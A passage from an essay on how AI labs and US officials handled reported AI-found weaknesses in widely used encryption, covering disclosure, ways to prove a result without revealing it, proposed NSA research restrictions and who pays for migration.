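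| Officials name it and defenders hurry | 9 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| Officials name it and defenders barely react | 9 months | 42 months | 33 months |

The labs and officials haven't published any estimate of this kind, so outsiders can't tell which row they expected. Cryptocurrency is the best argument for caution, because an official confirmation might cause a rush to sell without making anyone's coins safer.

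But much of the secret was out within days. Soghoian collects the clues. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit curves that runs on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Mowshowitz also notes in a timeline that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256.

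A foreign intelligence agency will have read all of this, but the person who runs a small hospital's computers probably hasn't, and has no official statement to show the finance department. By the second week of December, the official silence was probably hurting defenders more than attackers, whatever the merits of withholding the name in October. The labs and the government could confirm or correct the reports about elliptic curves and roughly estimate the cost of an attack without revealing the method.

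The labs can quash a rumour when they want to. On 4 December, according to Mowshowitz, the former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli trolled the internet with talk of a proof that P equals BQP. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including factoring. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it. But each rumour a company denies will lead people to read more into its silence about the rest.

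### Proving a result without revealing it

A lab could convince outsiders that it has an attack without explaining how the attack works. If the lab has enough computing power to run the attack, an outsider can generate a new public key and the lab can reply with the private key. Eric Lu did something similar in September when he posted a factor of RSA-260 and withheld his method for six days. But such a test can't demonstrate an attack that needs more computing power than anyone has, which may be what the labs have. A hash like Hoskinson's is even weaker evidence, because it proves only that someone had a particular text on a particular date.

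A zero-knowledge proof could do more, because it lets one person convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Google's quantum researchers used one in the spring of 2026, after they had designed a more efficient way for a quantum computer to attack 256-bit elliptic curves. They published what the attack would require and a zero-knowledge proof that they had the design, but withheld the design itself.

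Anthropic and OpenAI would find it difficult to copy this while hiding as much as they do now, because the statement being proved has to be public. To prove that they can attack a certain system in a certain number of steps, they would have to name the system and the number. Codebreakers also often rely on experiments and plausible assumptions to estimate how much computation an attack needs, and a zero-knowledge proof can't make such an estimate certain.

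A panel of trusted readers would be simpler. CIRG filled this role for the lattice papers, and a similar group could examine the withheld findings and disclose only which systems are affected and a range for the effort needed to break them. The labs would have to trust the panel not to leak, and Hoskinson's post gives them some reason to hesitate.

### Should anyone be looking?

The companies' statement cites *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, a Fortune essay by Goldwasser (2026). She supports "responsible disclosure" and closer coordination between the labs, security agencies and academics, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and respond to it. But she distinguishes being cautious about publishing discoveries from slowing discovery. In her view, cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, and nobody can assume that mathematics will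 stay within one country or a handful of labs.

Goldwasser has a commercial interest, which the article discloses. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. Most methods of doing this use structured lattices, so her company has a stake in how people react to Anthropic's papers. But her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and it has some historical support. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's GCHQ, worked out the system now called RSA in 1973, and academics in America invented it independently four years later.

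Secrecy has sometimes lasted longer. In the 1970s, IBM's designers of the DES cipher knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. They used it to make DES stronger and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academics published the technique about 15 years later. So a delay can be valuable if defenders use it well. But OpenAI seems to have needed only a month or so to match Anthropic, and a pause in codebreaking wouldn't stop general-purpose models from getting better at mathematics.

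The reported restrictions go well beyond a pause. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, summarises what Reuters says the NSA is considering:

- security clearances for certain cryptography research
- limits on what commercial users can ask AI models to find
- early access for the agency to important findings

Castro, who writes for a Washington technology think tank, says these could be the most significant American controls on such research since the 1990s. The NSA disputes reports that it asked the labs to pause, as Barrett notes.

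Requiring clearances would probably do the most damage. The US government normally grants them only to citizens, so the rule could exclude many of the people best able to check a result, including CIRG's members in Europe and Singapore. Early access would change less, because the labs already tell the government first, but it would give an agency whose job is to break codes official advance notice of every new weakness. The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian thinks is biased towards secrecy.

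Castro's historical examples explain the distrust. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted messages while government agencies held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the proposal. The NSA later influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating random numbers, so that someone who knew a secret about its constants could predict the output. NIST withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

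Vegter (2026) argues in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is* that the NSA's push to control this research is more worrying than the encryption scare, which he calls overblown. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that both large companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. The agency may also have more influence than the public knew. According to Constantin, Axios compared the NSA's private reviews of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

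Vegter is right to worry, because rules that officials negotiate in private are hard to challenge. But the case for leaving everything to the companies is weak. They object to anyone slowing "legitimate research", but they are restricting what their models will do for customers, so for now they decide whose research is legitimate.

Graham Lovelace (2026), who writes the newsletter Charting Gen AI, complained in a note on 3 December that the US government had praised the AI firms without asking why they were trying to crack secure systems in the first place. He argues that the companies make the discovery, and "the onus is now on US" to deal with it.

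Two days later the companies explained that they test what their models can do before releasing them, and that the weaknesses already existed. This is a good answer, but a partial one. If a model can find a flaw in widely used encryption, its maker should know before millions of people can use the model. Quantum computers had also made migration necessary long before this autumn, so the labs have mostly made an existing need more urgent.

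But Lovelace has a point about who pays. When a phone maker ships a bug, it pays for the patch. Nobody made the flaw in the mathematics, so its finders owe nothing, and everyone else has to pay to replace their systems sooner than planned. The eight technology companies promised on 2 December to help organisations migrate. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI offer no money, even to the volunteers who maintain much of the free encryption software the rest of the industry uses.
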